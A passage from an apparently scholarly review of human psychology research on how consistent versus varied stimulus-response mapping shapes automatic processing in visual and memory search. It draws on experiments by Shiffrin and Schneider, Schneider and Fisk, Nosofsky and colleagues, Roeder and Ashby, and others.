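The reversal made people miss more targets than in the control searches, but it did not reliably make them slower. If old targets attract attention, a list made up almost entirely of them might slow people down. Prinz suggests that people instead build a temporary record of the distractors they have just seen and pass over any letter that matches it, so it makes no difference that those distractors used to be targets. On his account, when a letter doesn't match, people check long-term memory, which still lists the new target as something to ignore.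 He points out that in Shiffrin and Schneider's Experiment 1, too, the reversal greatly increased missed targets but hardly affected false alarms.

The false alarms are not decisive, because old targets in Experiment 4 reduced detection without increasing false alarms. Attention can therefore go to the wrong character without producing a wrong "present" response. Prinz's explanation also cannot account for Experiment 4, where the current targets had the same training history whether or not an old target was on the screen. His search times are better evidence, although attention may work differently when everything in a long list has been a target and no letter stands out. Both kinds of learning could worsen performance after a reversal. Neither study measured them separately, which would require one condition with old targets as distractors and fresh letters as targets, and another with old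 distractors as targets and fresh letters as distractors.

Prinz agrees with Shiffrin and Schneider on the more basic point that people learn the role of each item. This agreement is useful because Experiments 1, 2 and 4 tested only eight people between them. In a second experiment, Prinz trained 16 people on two searches, each with its own targets and distractors, and then exchanged the distractors between the searches. The new pairings had no reliable effect on speed or errors, although they should have hurt performance if people had learned what distinguishes one particular set of letters from another. Reversing the roles of targets and distractors, however, raised the average scanning time from about 30 to 40 seconds and the proportion of missed targets from about 6% to 22%.

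## How much has to stay constant, and what

In the 1977 experiments, a character either kept one role for thousands of trials or repeatedly switched between two. Most of what people practise falls in between. The letter *c* usually sounds like a *k* in English, but not in "city", and a driver occasionally goes through a red light because a police officer is waving traffic on. If one exception ruined the learning, hardly any everyday skill could become automatic.

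It is also unclear what has to stay constant without exception. Under varied mapping, the letters changed roles, but the instructions and buttons stayed the same, and each letter kept its shape and name. In principle, people could have used any of these constant features to improve with practice.

### Letters that are distractors some of the time

Schneider and Fisk (1982), in *Degree of consistent training*, measured the effect of exceptions by varying how often a letter appeared as a distractor rather than the target. They trained nine students on nine letters chosen to be about equally easy to confuse. On each trial, the student saw one letter to look for, then 12 frames of four letters each, at 110 milliseconds per frame. The target appeared exactly once, and the student pressed one of four buttons to show where. Schneider and Fisk subtracted a third of the error rate from the accuracy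 so that guessing, which is right a quarter of the time, would score zero.

In each block of 85 training trials, four of the letters were each the target ten times. One of the four was never a distractor, and the other three were distractors on 5, 10 and 20 trials. Schneider and Fisk write these target-to-distractor ratios as 10:0, 10:5, 10:10 and 10:20. The remaining five letters each had a ratio of 9:61 and supplied the distractors whenever one of the four was the target. The students therefore looked for the four letters equally often and among the same distractors, and the letters differed only in how often they were distractors themselves.

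A test block followed every 12 training blocks, and in it the four letters appeared only as targets. Each student did 6,720 trials in all, and each of the four letters was the target on 840 of them.

| Ratio by trials | Share of the letter's trials on which it was the target | Ratio by frames | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:0 | 100% | 10:0 | Still rising at the end |
| 10:5 | 67% | about 10:59 | Still rising at the end |
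| 10:10 | 50% | about 10:118 | Still rising at the end |
| 10:20 | 33% | about 10:235 | Levelled off at about 57% |
| 9:61 | 13% | about 9:717 | Levelled off at about 52% |

The more often a letter was a distractor, the less people improved at finding it and the sooner they stopped improving. Accuracy for the 9:61 letters levelled off by the 19th of 72 training blocks, and for the 10:20 letter by the 37th.

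Neither how often people saw a letter nor how often they found it explains the difference. The 10:20 letter appeared on three times as many trials as the 10:0 letter, and during training people found it about 82% as many times. The benefit of consistency also emerged slowly. The letters differed clearly only from the fourth of the six tests, by which point each of the four had been the target more than 500 times.

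The individual comparisons are weaker than the overall trend. In the last two tests, no ratio differed reliably from the next one in the series (10:0 from 10:5, for example). Ratios two or more steps apart all differed, although the gap between 10:5 and 10:20 only just reached significance. With nine people, a real but gradual trend would look roughly like this, but these comparisons don't locate a cut-off. Schneider and Fisk put the point of no improvement at 10:20 because people did no better with that letter than with the 9:61 letters, but people also did not do reliably worse with it than with the 10:10 letter.

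Schneider and Fisk also describe the 10:10 letter in two ways. They say in one place that its rate of improvement was about halfway between the extremes, and in another that practice brings little if any improvement when a letter is equally likely to be a target or a distractor. Only the 10:0 letter improved reliably across the six tests, which favours the second description. But people ended up reliably better at finding the 10:10 letter than the 9:61 letters, which favours the first.

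An average curve can be smooth even when each person learns suddenly, for instance if some people have mastered a letter and others have not begun. But Schneider and Fisk report that individual students' curves were graded too. They suggest that automatic and controlled search run at the same time, and that a person finds the target when either one succeeds.

They close by quoting the psychologist William James, who advised in 1890 against allowing any exception until a new habit is secure, because one slip undoes a great deal of work. Exceptions did less harm in their data than James's warning suggests. The 10:5 letter was a distractor on a third of its trials, yet people still ended up performing much better with it than with the 9:61 letters.

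### Counting the exceptions

Schneider and Fisk warn that the ratios need careful interpretation. The ratios count trials, but a target appeared in only one frame of its trial, while a distractor appeared in almost every frame, 11.75 on average. Counted by frames, the 10:20 letter could equally be called a 10:235 letter, and even the 10:5 letter was a distractor about six times as often as it was a target.

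Schneider and Fisk think the important count is how often a person actively examines the letter and rejects it. They could not measure this, but it must lie between the other two counts. A rough guess is possible if a comparison takes 40 milliseconds, as in the worked example for the serial model. A person could then check two or three of the four letters in each frame, and would reject a given distractor about four times before reaching a target in the middle of the stream. The ratio for the 10:20 letter would then be roughly 10:80.

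So this experiment doesn't justify assuming that one exception in three is tolerable in another task. The tolerance probably depends on the task anyway. Schneider and Fisk cite studies of concept learning, in which people work out a rule from feedback, and report that people learn effectively nothing when the feedback is wrong on more than 30% of trials.

They also apply their result to reading. English spelling is inconsistent, and illiteracy was apparently about twice as common in English-speaking countries as in comparable European ones. That figure came from a personal communication, and countries differ in many ways besides spelling. The Initial Teaching Alphabet, which gives every sound its own symbol, offers a closer comparison. Children who began with it reportedly had about half the usual rate of reading disability and moved on to ordinary spelling in about six months with little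 difficulty. Early consistent practice did not hold them back as it had Shiffrin and Schneider's participants after the reversal, perhaps because ordinary spelling extends the first system instead of contradicting it.

### Searching while doing something else

Accuracy is an imperfect sign of automatic processing, because a controlled search can also be accurate given enough time. A stricter test is to give the person a second task during the search. Logan (1979), in *On the Use of a Concurrent Memory Load to Measure Attention and Automaticity*, had people search while also doing a short-term memory task. According to Schneider and Fisk, long practice at doing both eliminated the interference between the tasks when the search used consistent mapping, but not when it used varied mapping.

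Logan compared the two extremes of consistency. Schneider and Fisk gave a second task to their nine students, who had now practised letters at every degree of consistency. The main task was to find one of the 9:61 letters. On half of trials, one of the four other letters appeared instead, and the students had to report that too. Schneider and Fisk told them to protect their performance on the main task, and gave them accuracy feedback only on that task. From then on, all four letters were perfectly consistent, however consistent they had been in earlier practice.

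The students detected the 10:0 letter about 30 percentage points more often than the 10:20 letter. The gap was about 15 points when they had only one letter to look for. In the first five blocks, they detected the 10:10 letter 12% of the time and the 10:20 letter 5% of the time, which Schneider and Fisk regard as close to chance. The students could find these letters when they were looking for them, but not when their attention was on something else.

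This interpretation depends on the students having kept their attention on the main task, which they seem to have done. Their accuracy on it was only 5 points lower than when it was the only task. The difference was not significant, though nine people are too few to rule out a small drop. When they had to look for two of the 9:61 letters at once, accuracy fell by 25 points, so dividing their effort did hurt their performance on the main task.

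Even after 840 trials of consistent practice, people at first found the 10:0 letter hard to detect while doing another search. Detection of the trained letters rose by 39 points over the 40 blocks, and Schneider and Fisk think people were learning to combine the two searches. So consistent practice at a task on its own doesn't prepare people to do it well alongside a second task straight away. The 30-point gap lasted through all 40 blocks, although all four letters were now fully consistent. The effects of earlier inconsistent practice were slow to wear off, much as the effects of practice in the opposite role had been after the reversal.

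### Two fixed groups that swap roles

In a note at the end of their paper, Schneider and Fisk admit that they have not defined the consistent feature. In their experiment it was letter shape, but they suggest that people might also learn to detect a difference in colour between a target and its background, even if the colours themselves kept changing.

Shiffrin and Schneider had already tried something similar in Experiment 3 of Part II, where four new people practised two kinds of varied mapping, each with its own eight consonants. In the mixed condition, any of the eight could be in the memory set on one trial and a distractor on the next. In the categorical condition, the eight consonants formed two fixed groups of four. On each trial, one group, picked at random, supplied the memory set and the other supplied the distractors.

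The trials below are invented to fit the design, with a memory set of two.

| Trial | Categorical: look for | Categorical: distractors | Mixed: look for | Mixed: distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F G | C D H N | R X | B T V Z |
| 2 | D H | F G M P | B V | J R X Z |
| 3 | C N | F G M P | J Z | B T V X |

In both conditions a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. But in the categorical condition F always had the same role as G, M and P. Participants could tell from an F alone which group it belonged to, but not whether to report it.

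Shiffrin and Schneider made the groups hard to learn by putting letters that look alike, such as M and N, in different groups. Over 24 sessions of about an hour, each person did more than 4,600 trials in each condition, half with a memory set of two and half with a memory set of four.

In both conditions, people at first did better with two letters in memory than with four. This gap never changed in the mixed condition, but in the categorical condition it shrank and was gone after 20 to 25 sessions. People also did better in the categorical condition, with either two or four letters, than in the easiest mixed condition.

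Shiffrin and Schneider's explanation is that people stopped comparing letters and began comparing groups. Suppose the memory set is F, G, M and P, and the frame contains C and G. A full search by letter could take up to eight comparisons and three switches. A person who knows the groups can instead proceed as follows:

1. Note that the memory set comes from the F group.
2. See C, which brings its own group to mind. It isn't the F group, so move on.
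3. See G, which brings the F group to mind. This matches, so report a target.

That takes two comparisons, however many letters are in memory. The method saves time only if each letter brings its group to mind automatically, because having to search memory for the group would cancel the gain. Shiffrin and Schneider inferred this from the results rather than measuring it directly, but the inference is reasonable.

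On their account, the first step of the search, from letter to group, had become automatic because each letter always belonged to the same group. The second step, from group to response, remained controlled because either group could be the one to report. They distinguish this automatic encoding of a category from automatic detection, in which a target draws attention by itself and no search is needed.

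### What happened when the roles became fixed

After the 24 sessions, Shiffrin and Schneider switched both conditions to consistent mapping. Targets now always came from one set of four letters, and distractors from the other four. If people had still been searching in a controlled way, they should have improved again once the letters' roles stopped changing.

Accuracy rose quickly with consistent mapping, and by the fourth session people were detecting both targets on more than 90% of trials in the mixed condition and more than 95% in the categorical condition. Shiffrin and Schneider then shortened the frames to 160 milliseconds. Performance kept improving, and the differences between the conditions and between the memory-set sizes nearly disappeared.

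The rise in the categorical condition shows that people could still improve after learning the groups, even though knowing them had already made memory-set size irrelevant. People had needed 20 or more sessions to learn those groups, so Shiffrin and Schneider doubt that they learned a new category in only four sessions in the mixed condition. They conclude from the rise in the mixed condition that automatic detection does not require a category.

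That second argument is weaker than it looks, because people might have learned the new category far faster than the old ones. Under varied mapping, they could identify a group only from which letters appeared together. Consistent mapping added a much better clue, since every trial confirmed that the same four letters were the ones to report.

The experiment also had only four participants and was still running when the paper appeared. In earlier versions, some people never showed any sign of searching by category, perhaps because they did not notice the groups.

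In the categorical condition, each letter had a fixed role once a person knew which group was the target on that trial, but people apparently failed to exploit this regularity. With two possible target groups and eight letters, they had only 16 combinations to learn over thousands of trials. If practice had automated these combinations, fixing the letters' roles across trials should have brought little further gain. The large gain suggests that people were still working out the second step on each trial, although fixed roles also meant they no longer had to remember which group they were looking for. Even when context determines the response, as being in the driver's seat determines how to respond to a red light, practice doesn't seem to make the response automatic if the context changes every few seconds.

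### Restructuring

In *Restructuring versus Automaticity* (1985), Patricia Cheng argued that gains psychologists had attributed to automatic processing could come from restructuring, in which people find a different procedure with fewer or better-organised steps. Someone who has to add up ten twos can learn to add very quickly, or can multiply. Both look like improvement with practice, but switching to multiplication makes no step automatic. Similarly, people in the 1977 experiments with digits and consonants could look for any digit instead of particular ones.

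People reorganise a controlled search when the materials allow it. Shiffrin and Schneider review several examples. When people had memorised a list of two-digit numbers, they sometimes compared the tens digit first and went on to the units only if it matched. When they searched for a number in a particular colour among numbers in many colours, their search time depended mostly on how many items had that colour, even though the target colour kept changing.

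Schneider and Shiffrin replied in the same year with *Categorization (Restructuring) and Automatization: Two Separable Factors*, arguing that categorization and automatization both happen and that experiments can tell them apart. Two results in Part II already supported them. After digits and consonants were reversed, the categories were just as useful as before, yet people found far fewer targets. In the categorical condition of Experiment 3, people who were already searching by category improved sharply when the roles became fixed. If searching by category were the whole benefit of consistent mapping, neither change should have made much difference.

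These results are evidence against the specific proposal that people under consistent mapping merely search by category. They are weaker evidence against restructuring in general, because the experiment could not rule out every possible reorganisation. A supporter of restructuring could argue that the fixed roles let people stop consulting the memory set altogether, which also removes a step.

Cheng's account differs on what practice does with a regularity, but it still requires one, because a person can restructure a search around a category only if the same items keep belonging to it. In the mixed condition of Experiment 3, the letters had no lasting groups, and people found no shortcut in 24 sessions.

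### Fixed relations between changing items

Some regularities, unlike categories, are properties of several items taken together rather than of a single item. Suppose the task is always to report the largest digit on the screen. A 5 is the target when it appears with 2 and 3, and a distractor when it appears with 8. The rule and the order of the digits never change, but every digit except the lowest and the highest changes roles from trial to trial. An experimenter who considered each digit separately would therefore call the mapping varied.

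In *Is Consistent Mapping Necessary for High-Speed Search?*, Durso and colleagues (1987) challenged the idea that fast search requires items with fixed roles. In *Examination of the Role of "Higher-Order" Consistency in Skill Development*, Fisk and colleagues (1988) treated a constant rule or relation as a kind of consistency in its own right, "higher-order" because it doesn't depend on any particular item keeping the same role.

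If people can learn to search quickly by using such a relation, then the narrow claim that each item must keep its role is false. The broader claim that something must stay constant could still be true, but it might be empty, because a determined theorist can find something constant in almost any task.

Logan and Etherton (1994) showed that a constant feature of the display is not enough if people ignore it. In *What Is Learned During Automatization?*, they had people decide whether either of two words belonged to a target category, such as metals. The mapping was consistent throughout, but they also controlled whether the pairing was. For example, "copper" might always appear with "chair", or with a different word each time, but it was always a target.

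Logan and Etherton had people practice with fixed pairs of words, then rearranged the words into new pairs. The new pairs disrupted performance if people had needed to attend to both words during practice, but not if a cue had told them which word to look at. People therefore learned which words went together only when they attended to both, even though the pairs had been fixed in both cases.

This may help explain why Prinz found no reliable effect when he swapped the distractors between two practised searches. His participants were scanning long lists for a few letters and had no reason to notice which distractors went with which targets. The pairing is much harder to miss when there are only two words on the screen and both must be read.

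### Rules and responses

People may also learn different regularities from the same stimuli, depending on how they learn to sort them. Roeder and Ashby (2016), in *What is Automatized during Perceptual Categorization?*, tested this with disks whose stripes varied in width and tilt. People sorted each disk into category A or B by pressing one of two keys.

For 17 people, the categories followed a rule they could put into words. Disks with very thin or very thick stripes belonged to A, and disks with medium stripes to B. For another 10, the boundary ran diagonally, so they had to combine stripe width and tilt in a way that is hard to describe. Psychologists call the first task rule-based and the second information-integration. Earlier studies suggested that people start the first by reasoning about rules and learn the second more like a physical skill.

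The categories changed every third session. The rule-based group then had to sort the disks by tilt, and the other group had to use a diagonal boundary at right angles to the first. The disks and keys stayed the same. Half of the disks, which Roeder and Ashby call congruent, had the same correct key under both arrangements. The other half, the incongruent disks, had a different correct key in the sessions with changed categories.

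By the end of session 20, people had spent 14 sessions on the main categories and six on the others. An incongruent disk had therefore required one key in 70% of sessions and the other in 30%. If practice links particular disks to particular keys, people should have done worse with the incongruent disks, even on days when the main categories applied. If practice automates the rule, the two kinds of disk should have been equally easy. Accuracy in session 20 was as follows:

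| Main categories | Congruent disks | Incongruent disks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 87.1% | 88.0% |
| Information-integration | 89.3% | 82.1% |

The conflicting sessions hurt the information-integration group only on the disks whose key had changed, but the rule-based group showed no such selective effect. Roeder and Ashby conclude that practice automates rules in rule-based tasks and stimulus-response links in information-integration tasks.

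The evidence is stronger for the second half of that conclusion. Roeder and Ashby calculated that, given the data, a difference between congruent and incongruent disks was 11.5 times as probable as no difference in the information-integration group. In the rule-based group, no difference was only about three times as probable as a difference. The rule-based group also did worse with incongruent disks on the days when they had to sort by tilt. Roeder and Ashby suggest that the more heavily practised width rule sometimes interfered.

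"Automatic" also has a weaker meaning here than in the search experiments. Roeder and Ashby judged automaticity mainly by steady accuracy and by performance during a second task. They did not ask people to respond quickly, and they accept that more practice would have changed the behaviour further.

Further experiments by Kovacs suggest that the training linked a set of stimuli with similar values on one visual dimension, such as medium stripe width, to a common movement, rather than making an abstract, verbal rule automatic. Kovacs and Ashby (2022) note that few studies have examined exactly what becomes automatic over long practice, so the question is still fairly open.

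Kovacs's interpretation fits an earlier finding that Roeder and Ashby describe. After more than 10,000 trials, swapping the two response keys disrupted people's performance in both kinds of task, and they hardly recovered in 600 trials. Someone who had automated only the abstract rule "medium stripes are B" should have learned the new key more easily.

It also explains why the incongruent disks caused the rule-based group no special trouble. A link from medium stripes to the B key was right in all 14 sessions with the main categories. In the other six sessions, the tilt days, it was right about half the time, because about half of the disks with medium stripes called for B. Overall, it was right roughly 85% of the time. Congruent and incongruent disks share this link, so the conflict on tilt days should have weakened it equally for both. A link from each particular disk to a key, by contrast,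 would have been right 100% of the time for congruent disks and 70% of the time for incongruent ones. The two groups may therefore have learned in much the same way, but from different descriptions of the disks.

### Which description of the stimulus counts

However, a theory must limit which descriptions of a task can make it count as consistent. Even the original varied-mapping search had one constant rule, to press "present" if the display contained a member of the memory set. If that rule counted, varied mapping would be consistent too, and no result could disprove the claim that practice automates only what is consistent.

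The rule doesn't help because the person can apply it only after finding out whether the K matches the memory set. That depends on the set as well as the letter, so the person has to compare the K with the letters in memory, and this comparison is the slow step. In the categorical condition of Experiment 3, by contrast, a K would have belonged to the same group on every trial, so people could learn to recognise the group directly from the letter.

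The term "consistent" therefore applies better to a single step of a task than to the whole task. A step is consistent if the same input nearly always requires the same output. The input, such as a letter, a stripe width or a pair of words, must be something the person already has when the step begins and attends to. The output can be an action, such as a button press, or an intermediate result, such as the group a letter belongs to. "Nearly always" has no fixed threshold, because the benefit of practice seems to shrink gradually as exceptions accumulate.

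With this definition, the claim can be tested, as long as the psychologist names the step before seeing the results. In Experiment 3, the step from letter to group was consistent and the step from group to response was not. Memory-set size should therefore have stopped mattering, while some search should have remained until the roles were fixed, and both happened. It is hard to know in advance which input people will use. Roeder and Ashby's two groups saw the same disks and pressed the same keys, and a prompt at the start of each session indicated whether the "usual" or the "other" categories applied. The disk and the prompt together always determined the right key, but after 20 sessions, people in the information-integration group still made more mistakes on the disks whose key depended on the prompt.

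## What practice stores under each kind of mapping

Even when a step is consistent, a person could learn different things from practising it. Suppose someone has searched for digits among consonants for several weeks. A 7 might now draw their attention, prompt them to press the "present" button, or remind them that it is a digit and that they should report digits. Any of these would make the search fast and nearly insensitive to load, but each would affect other tasks differently.

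| What practice stores | Effect when the item appears | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| An attention response | The item draws attention | Old targets distract people even where they are irrelevant |
| An item-response link | The item prompts its usual response | Practice helps even with one item on the screen, but people must learn each item separately |
| Category membership | The item brings its group to mind | Practice still helps when whole groups swap roles, if the person knows which group to report |

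In Shiffrin and Schneider's experiment with the two diagonals, old targets reduced detection without increasing false alarms. This result is evidence for an attention response and fits Schneider and Shiffrin's description of automatic detection as needing attention only when a target appears.

Practice could change other parts of a search too. Hillstrom and Logan divide a combined visual and memory search into stages, such as giving some items priority, identifying them and selecting a response. They also mention that people might switch from checking items one by one in short-term memory to checking them all at once in long-term memory. An experimenter can largely remove the role of attention by showing a single item in the middle of the screen, so that nothing competes with it.

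### Consistent, varied and all-new pictures

Nosofsky, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *An Exemplar-Familiarity Model Predicts Short-Term and Long-Term Probe Recognition*, used this method with 150 students. On each trial, the student saw a list of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pictures of objects, each for one second. A single test picture, the probe, then appeared, and the student judged whether it was old (on the list just shown) or new. There were 50 students in each of three conditions:

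- **Consistent mapping:** Each student had 32 pictures in two fixed sets of 16. The lists and old probes always came from one set, and the new probes from the other.
- **Varied mapping:** Each student had 32 pictures, and any of them could be on the list on one trial and a new probe on the next.
- **All-new:** Every trial used pictures that had not appeared on any earlier trial.

The all-new condition provides a baseline that the 1977 experiments lacked. These students could get used to the procedure, but they could not learn anything useful about particular pictures. People should do better than this baseline under consistent mapping if memories of earlier trials help, and worse under varied mapping if those memories mislead them.

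With two pictures on the list, students took an average of 602 milliseconds to reject a new probe under consistent mapping, 724 in the all-new condition and 734 under varied mapping. The difference between the last two is small, but students were slower and made more errors under varied mapping than in the all-new condition at every list length. Banks and Atkinson had found a similar difference in speed with words in 1974. When they pressed people to answer quickly, errors with repeated words were mostly false alarms, while errors with fresh words were mostly misses. One would expect this pattern if people confuse words from earlier lists with words from the current list.

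Longer lists slowed students in the varied-mapping and all-new conditions, but each extra picture added less time than the one before. Under consistent mapping, list length had no effect on the time to reject new probes and only a small effect on the time to recognize old ones.

For old probes, the effect of list length came almost entirely from lag, which is how far back in the list the picture had appeared (1 for the last picture, 2 for the one before it). At a given lag, list length made little or no difference. This is hard to reconcile with an exhaustive search of the list, which should depend on the list's length rather than the picture's position.

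### The exemplar-familiarity model

Nosofsky and colleagues explain these results without any item-by-item search. In their model, each picture on the list leaves its own record in memory, called an exemplar. The probe activates all the exemplars at once, and the stronger their total activation, the more familiar the probe seems. The model works as follows:

1. An exemplar with lag *j* has strength *m*ⱼ = α + *j*^(−β). Strength falls quickly at first and then levels off near α.
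2. The probe activates its own exemplar with the full strength *m*ⱼ, and every other exemplar with strength *s* × *m*ⱼ. The number *s*, between 0 and 1, represents how similar different pictures are in memory.
3. Adding these activations to a constant *B*, for background memories from earlier lists and from outside the experiment, gives the total *A*.
4. The person compares *A* with a criterion, *k* = *u* + *vM*, where *M* is the list length. The criterion rises with list length because longer lists make every probe seem more familiar.
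5. The decision then builds up in small steps. Each step goes towards "old" with probability *A*/(*A* + *k*), and otherwise towards "new". The person responds when the steps reach a threshold on either side.

If most steps go the same way, the response is fast and usually correct. If each step is about equally likely to go either way, the steps keep cancelling out, so the response is slow and more often wrong.

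The best-fitting value of *s* was 0.107 under varied mapping, 0.056 in the all-new condition and 0.003 under consistent mapping. Take a new probe after a list of four pictures under varied mapping. The strengths of the four exemplars add up to 9.32, so together they contribute 0.107 × 9.32, or about 1.00. The background adds 1.72, which makes *A* about 2.71. The criterion is 3.47, so 44% of steps go towards "old" and 56% go towards the correct answer. The same arithmetic gives these percentages of correct steps for new probes:

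| | List of 4 | List of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Varied mapping | 56.1% | 52.0% |
| All-new | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Consistent mapping | 68.3% | 68.0% |

Under consistent mapping, exemplars of other pictures add almost nothing to the familiarity of a new probe, so their number hardly matters. Under varied mapping, each one adds a little, and with 16 pictures each step of the decision is close to 50/50.

The model has ten adjustable numbers, so a good fit isn't surprising in itself, but it cannot fit just any data. When Nosofsky and colleagues replaced the real response times with invented ones that rose in a straight line, the misfit was more than six times as large as for the real data. Requiring *s* to be the same in all three conditions more than doubled the misfit to the real data.

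However, the model measures the effect of mapping better than it explains it. The pictures came from the same collection in every condition, so the differences in *s* must reflect memory or strategy. Nosofsky and colleagues suggest that students under consistent mapping formed two distinct long-term categories, while students under varied mapping relied less on what a picture looked like because they had to concentrate on when they had seen it. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after fitting the model.

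Nosofsky and colleagues had expected memories of earlier lists to make the background term *B* larger under varied mapping than in the all-new condition. But the two values were nearly equal in the main analysis, and an analysis of individual students gave a lower value for varied mapping (2.89 against 4.29). A picture that appears for the first time may also have distinctive features that help people recognise or reject it, which could explain some of the all-new condition's advantage.

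### How old memories help and mislead

*Tracking the Development of Automaticity in Memory Search with Human Electrophysiology* (Cao, Busey and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of the model, in which people may store each earlier probe together with the response it required. When the picture appears again, both these records and the exemplars from the current list drive the decision.

Suppose a picture of a kettle has been the probe 12 times. Under consistent mapping, all 12 records might carry the response "new", so retrieving any of them helps. Under varied mapping, about six carry "old" and six carry "new". None of these records shows whether the kettle was on the latest list, and retrieving one with the wrong response biases the decision toward an error. People store records under both mappings, but these records are useful only under consistent mapping. Under varied mapping,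 people do best if they can limit retrieval to the current list.

A simpler possible explanation for the 2014 results is that students called a picture "old" whenever it seemed very familiar. The average list had 6.2 pictures, so over 125 trials a student under consistent mapping saw each picture from the "old" set on about 48 lists. Each picture from the "new" set appeared only about four times, always as a probe. A student could have done well by noticing this difference, without linking any picture to a response.

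Cao, Shiffrin and Nosofsky (2017), in *Item Frequency in Probe-Recognition Memory Search*, tested this by making some items appear more often than others. Frequent appearances improved performance on both old and new probes under consistent mapping, and worsened it on both under varied mapping. Stored responses explain this pattern better than familiarity, which alone would have made frequent items easier to accept when old and harder to reject when new under both mappings.

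*Familiarity and categorization processes in memory search*, a companion to the 2014 study, found a similar contrast in highly practised people. Under varied mapping, repeating a new probe across trials made people slower to reject it and more likely to call it old. This did not happen under consistent mapping. So even after extensive practice, memories of earlier trials still caused errors when the mapping varied.

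### Separate items or whole categories

A person under consistent mapping could learn 32 separate links from items to responses, or learn two groups and attach a response to each. Cao, Nosofsky and Shiffrin studied this question in *Item Learning vs. High-Level Categorization in Consistent-Mapping Memory Search* (2016) and *The Development of Automaticity in Short-Term Memory Search* (2017). Like the categorical condition in Shiffrin and Schneider's Experiment 3, the important condition in the 2017 paper had two fixed groups that swapped roles. When the roles swap, links from items to responses are useless, but knowledge of the groups still helps.

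When the groups were arbitrary, people did about as badly as under ordinary varied mapping, and much worse than under consistent mapping. The early benefit of consistent mapping therefore seems to come from item-response links. When the groups were familiar categories, performance came close to that under consistent mapping if people had enough practice or the experimenters made it easier to switch between categories. Cao and colleagues conclude that people learn item-response links quickly and categories slowly, but that categories eventually make the search more efficient. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants also learned arbitrary groups of letters slowly.

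The benefit of categories could come from resemblance, because members of a familiar category often look alike or have related meanings. *Unpacking similarity effects in visual memory search* tested this by measuring visual and semantic similarity separately. Both affected response times, but category membership still affected long-term memory search after the analysis removed their effects. People therefore appear to use the category itself, not just the features its members share.

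### How much practice consistent mapping needs

In the 2014 study, the advantage of consistent mapping appeared in an average over just 100 trials, after 25 practice trials. Cao and colleagues found an even clearer effect in 2018. They tested people on only eight pictures in each 100-trial block, so each picture was the probe about 12 times. People responded more slowly and made more errors when the list grew from two to four pictures under varied mapping, but not under consistent mapping.

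Cao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people studied the lists. Each picture to be remembered appeared on one side of the screen, with an irrelevant picture on the other. While a person holds a picture in visual working memory, the signal over the side of the brain opposite the picture differs from the signal over the other side. This difference, called contralateral delay activity, was smaller under consistent mapping in the 13 people whose data they analysed, which suggests that people were putting less effort into holding the pictures in mind.

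In earlier studies by Woodman and colleagues, people looked for the same target on seven trials in a row, and this signal fell with each repetition. People can apparently begin to rely partly on long-term memory within a few trials.

A second electrical measure of memory load differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Contralateral delay activity did not increase as more pictures appeared, although longer lists made the varied-mapping task harder. Cao and colleagues suggest that people were actively holding only the latest picture in memory. Because the experimenters explained the two mappings after the practice blocks, people under consistent mapping may also have deliberately stopped trying to remember the lists. The smaller signal is compatible with people using either item-response links or categories.

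These findings contradict any general claim that load stops mattering only after thousands of trials of consistent practice. They do not show that everything Shiffrin and Schneider called automatic develops so quickly. In the 2014 study, lag still affected old probes under consistent mapping, so students were still using the current list. Neither study tested whether the responses were hard to suppress. The pictures were easy to tell apart and the probe appeared alone, whereas people in the 1977 experiments had to find characters in crowded, rapidly changing displays. The most likely explanation is that people can learn the answer for a distinctive picture in a dozen trials but take far longer to learn to notice a letter among similar ones.

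### Remembering shapes as button presses

In a recognition test, an item-response link lets people answer without remembering the current list. A link can also help when they need to remember the list. Cochrane and Green (2023) showed this in *Working memory is supported by learning to represent items as actions*, a study of 151 students in five conditions. On each trial, students saw two to six tilted shapes and then reported them by pressing buttons. There were six possible tilts and six buttons.

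For one group, the mapping from shape to button was consistent, because each position in the order of tilts always had the same button. For another, the mapping changed randomly on every trial, so students could not know which button a shape would need until the response screen appeared. Both groups had a different sequence to remember each time.

Students with constant buttons improved over 120 trials, but those with random buttons did not reliably improve. The groups began at about the same level, and by the last 30 trials the constant group was more accurate. Cochrane and Green suggest that students learned to remember a shape as a planned movement, such as "left hand, middle button".

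The random group also had to look for the right button before responding, which might have interfered with memory. Cochrane and Green gave another group constant buttons but added a visual search before the response. These students started lower but improved more than the random group. However, their final memory span was not reliably higher than the random group's, so this control only partly rules out interference from the search.

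In another condition, the buttons stayed the same for 30 trials and then changed. Students seemed to learn faster in later blocks, as if they had learned that each new set of buttons would last for a while. This evidence is weaker, because a similar speed-up appeared in the analysis of the random group, which had nothing to learn. Cochrane and Green regard the random group's speed-up as probably spurious. Adding the visual search also removed the learning within blocks. Cochrane and Green cannot tell whether students learned gradually or noticed the pattern at some point.

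### The most that an item alone can tell

An item-response link can produce the right response on at most max(*p*, 1 − *p*) of an item's trials, where *p* is the share of those trials on which the item is a target. Suppose a person responds to the item without using any other information and reports it with probability *q*. They are right on a share *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) of its trials. This expression is linear in *q*, so it is highest when the person always reports the item or always ignores it, whichever is right more often.

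The table applies this to the four training ratios that Schneider and Fisk used. Its figures are calculated, not experimental results. The last column shows the uncertainty in bits that remains after seeing the item, given by −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Targets to distractors | *p* | Best fixed response | Right at most | Remaining uncertainty |
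|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:0 | 1 | Report | 100% | 0 bits |
| 10:5 | 2/3 | Report | 67% | 0.92 bits |
| 10:10 | 1/2 | Either | 50% | 1 bit |
| 10:20 | 1/3 | Ignore | 67% | 0.92 bits |

Practice cannot raise these limits, because the item does not contain the missing information. A person can do better only by using something else, such as the memory set. One exception in three leaves nearly as much uncertainty as a completely inconsistent item, while one exception in 20 leaves about 0.29 bits.

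The limits alone do not predict Schneider and Fisk's results. The 10:5 and 10:20 letters have the same limit, but people became better at finding the 10:5 letter. The two letters differ in which response is usually right. Always ignoring the 10:20 letter is right on two-thirds of its trials but wrong whenever the letter is the target, and those were the trials on which Schneider and Fisk measured accuracy.

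It also matters what we count. Always ignoring the 10:5 letter would have been right in about 86% of frames, yet people learned to find it fairly well. This suggests either that frames are the wrong thing to count, or that finding a target matters more to people than avoiding a distraction, whereas the formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

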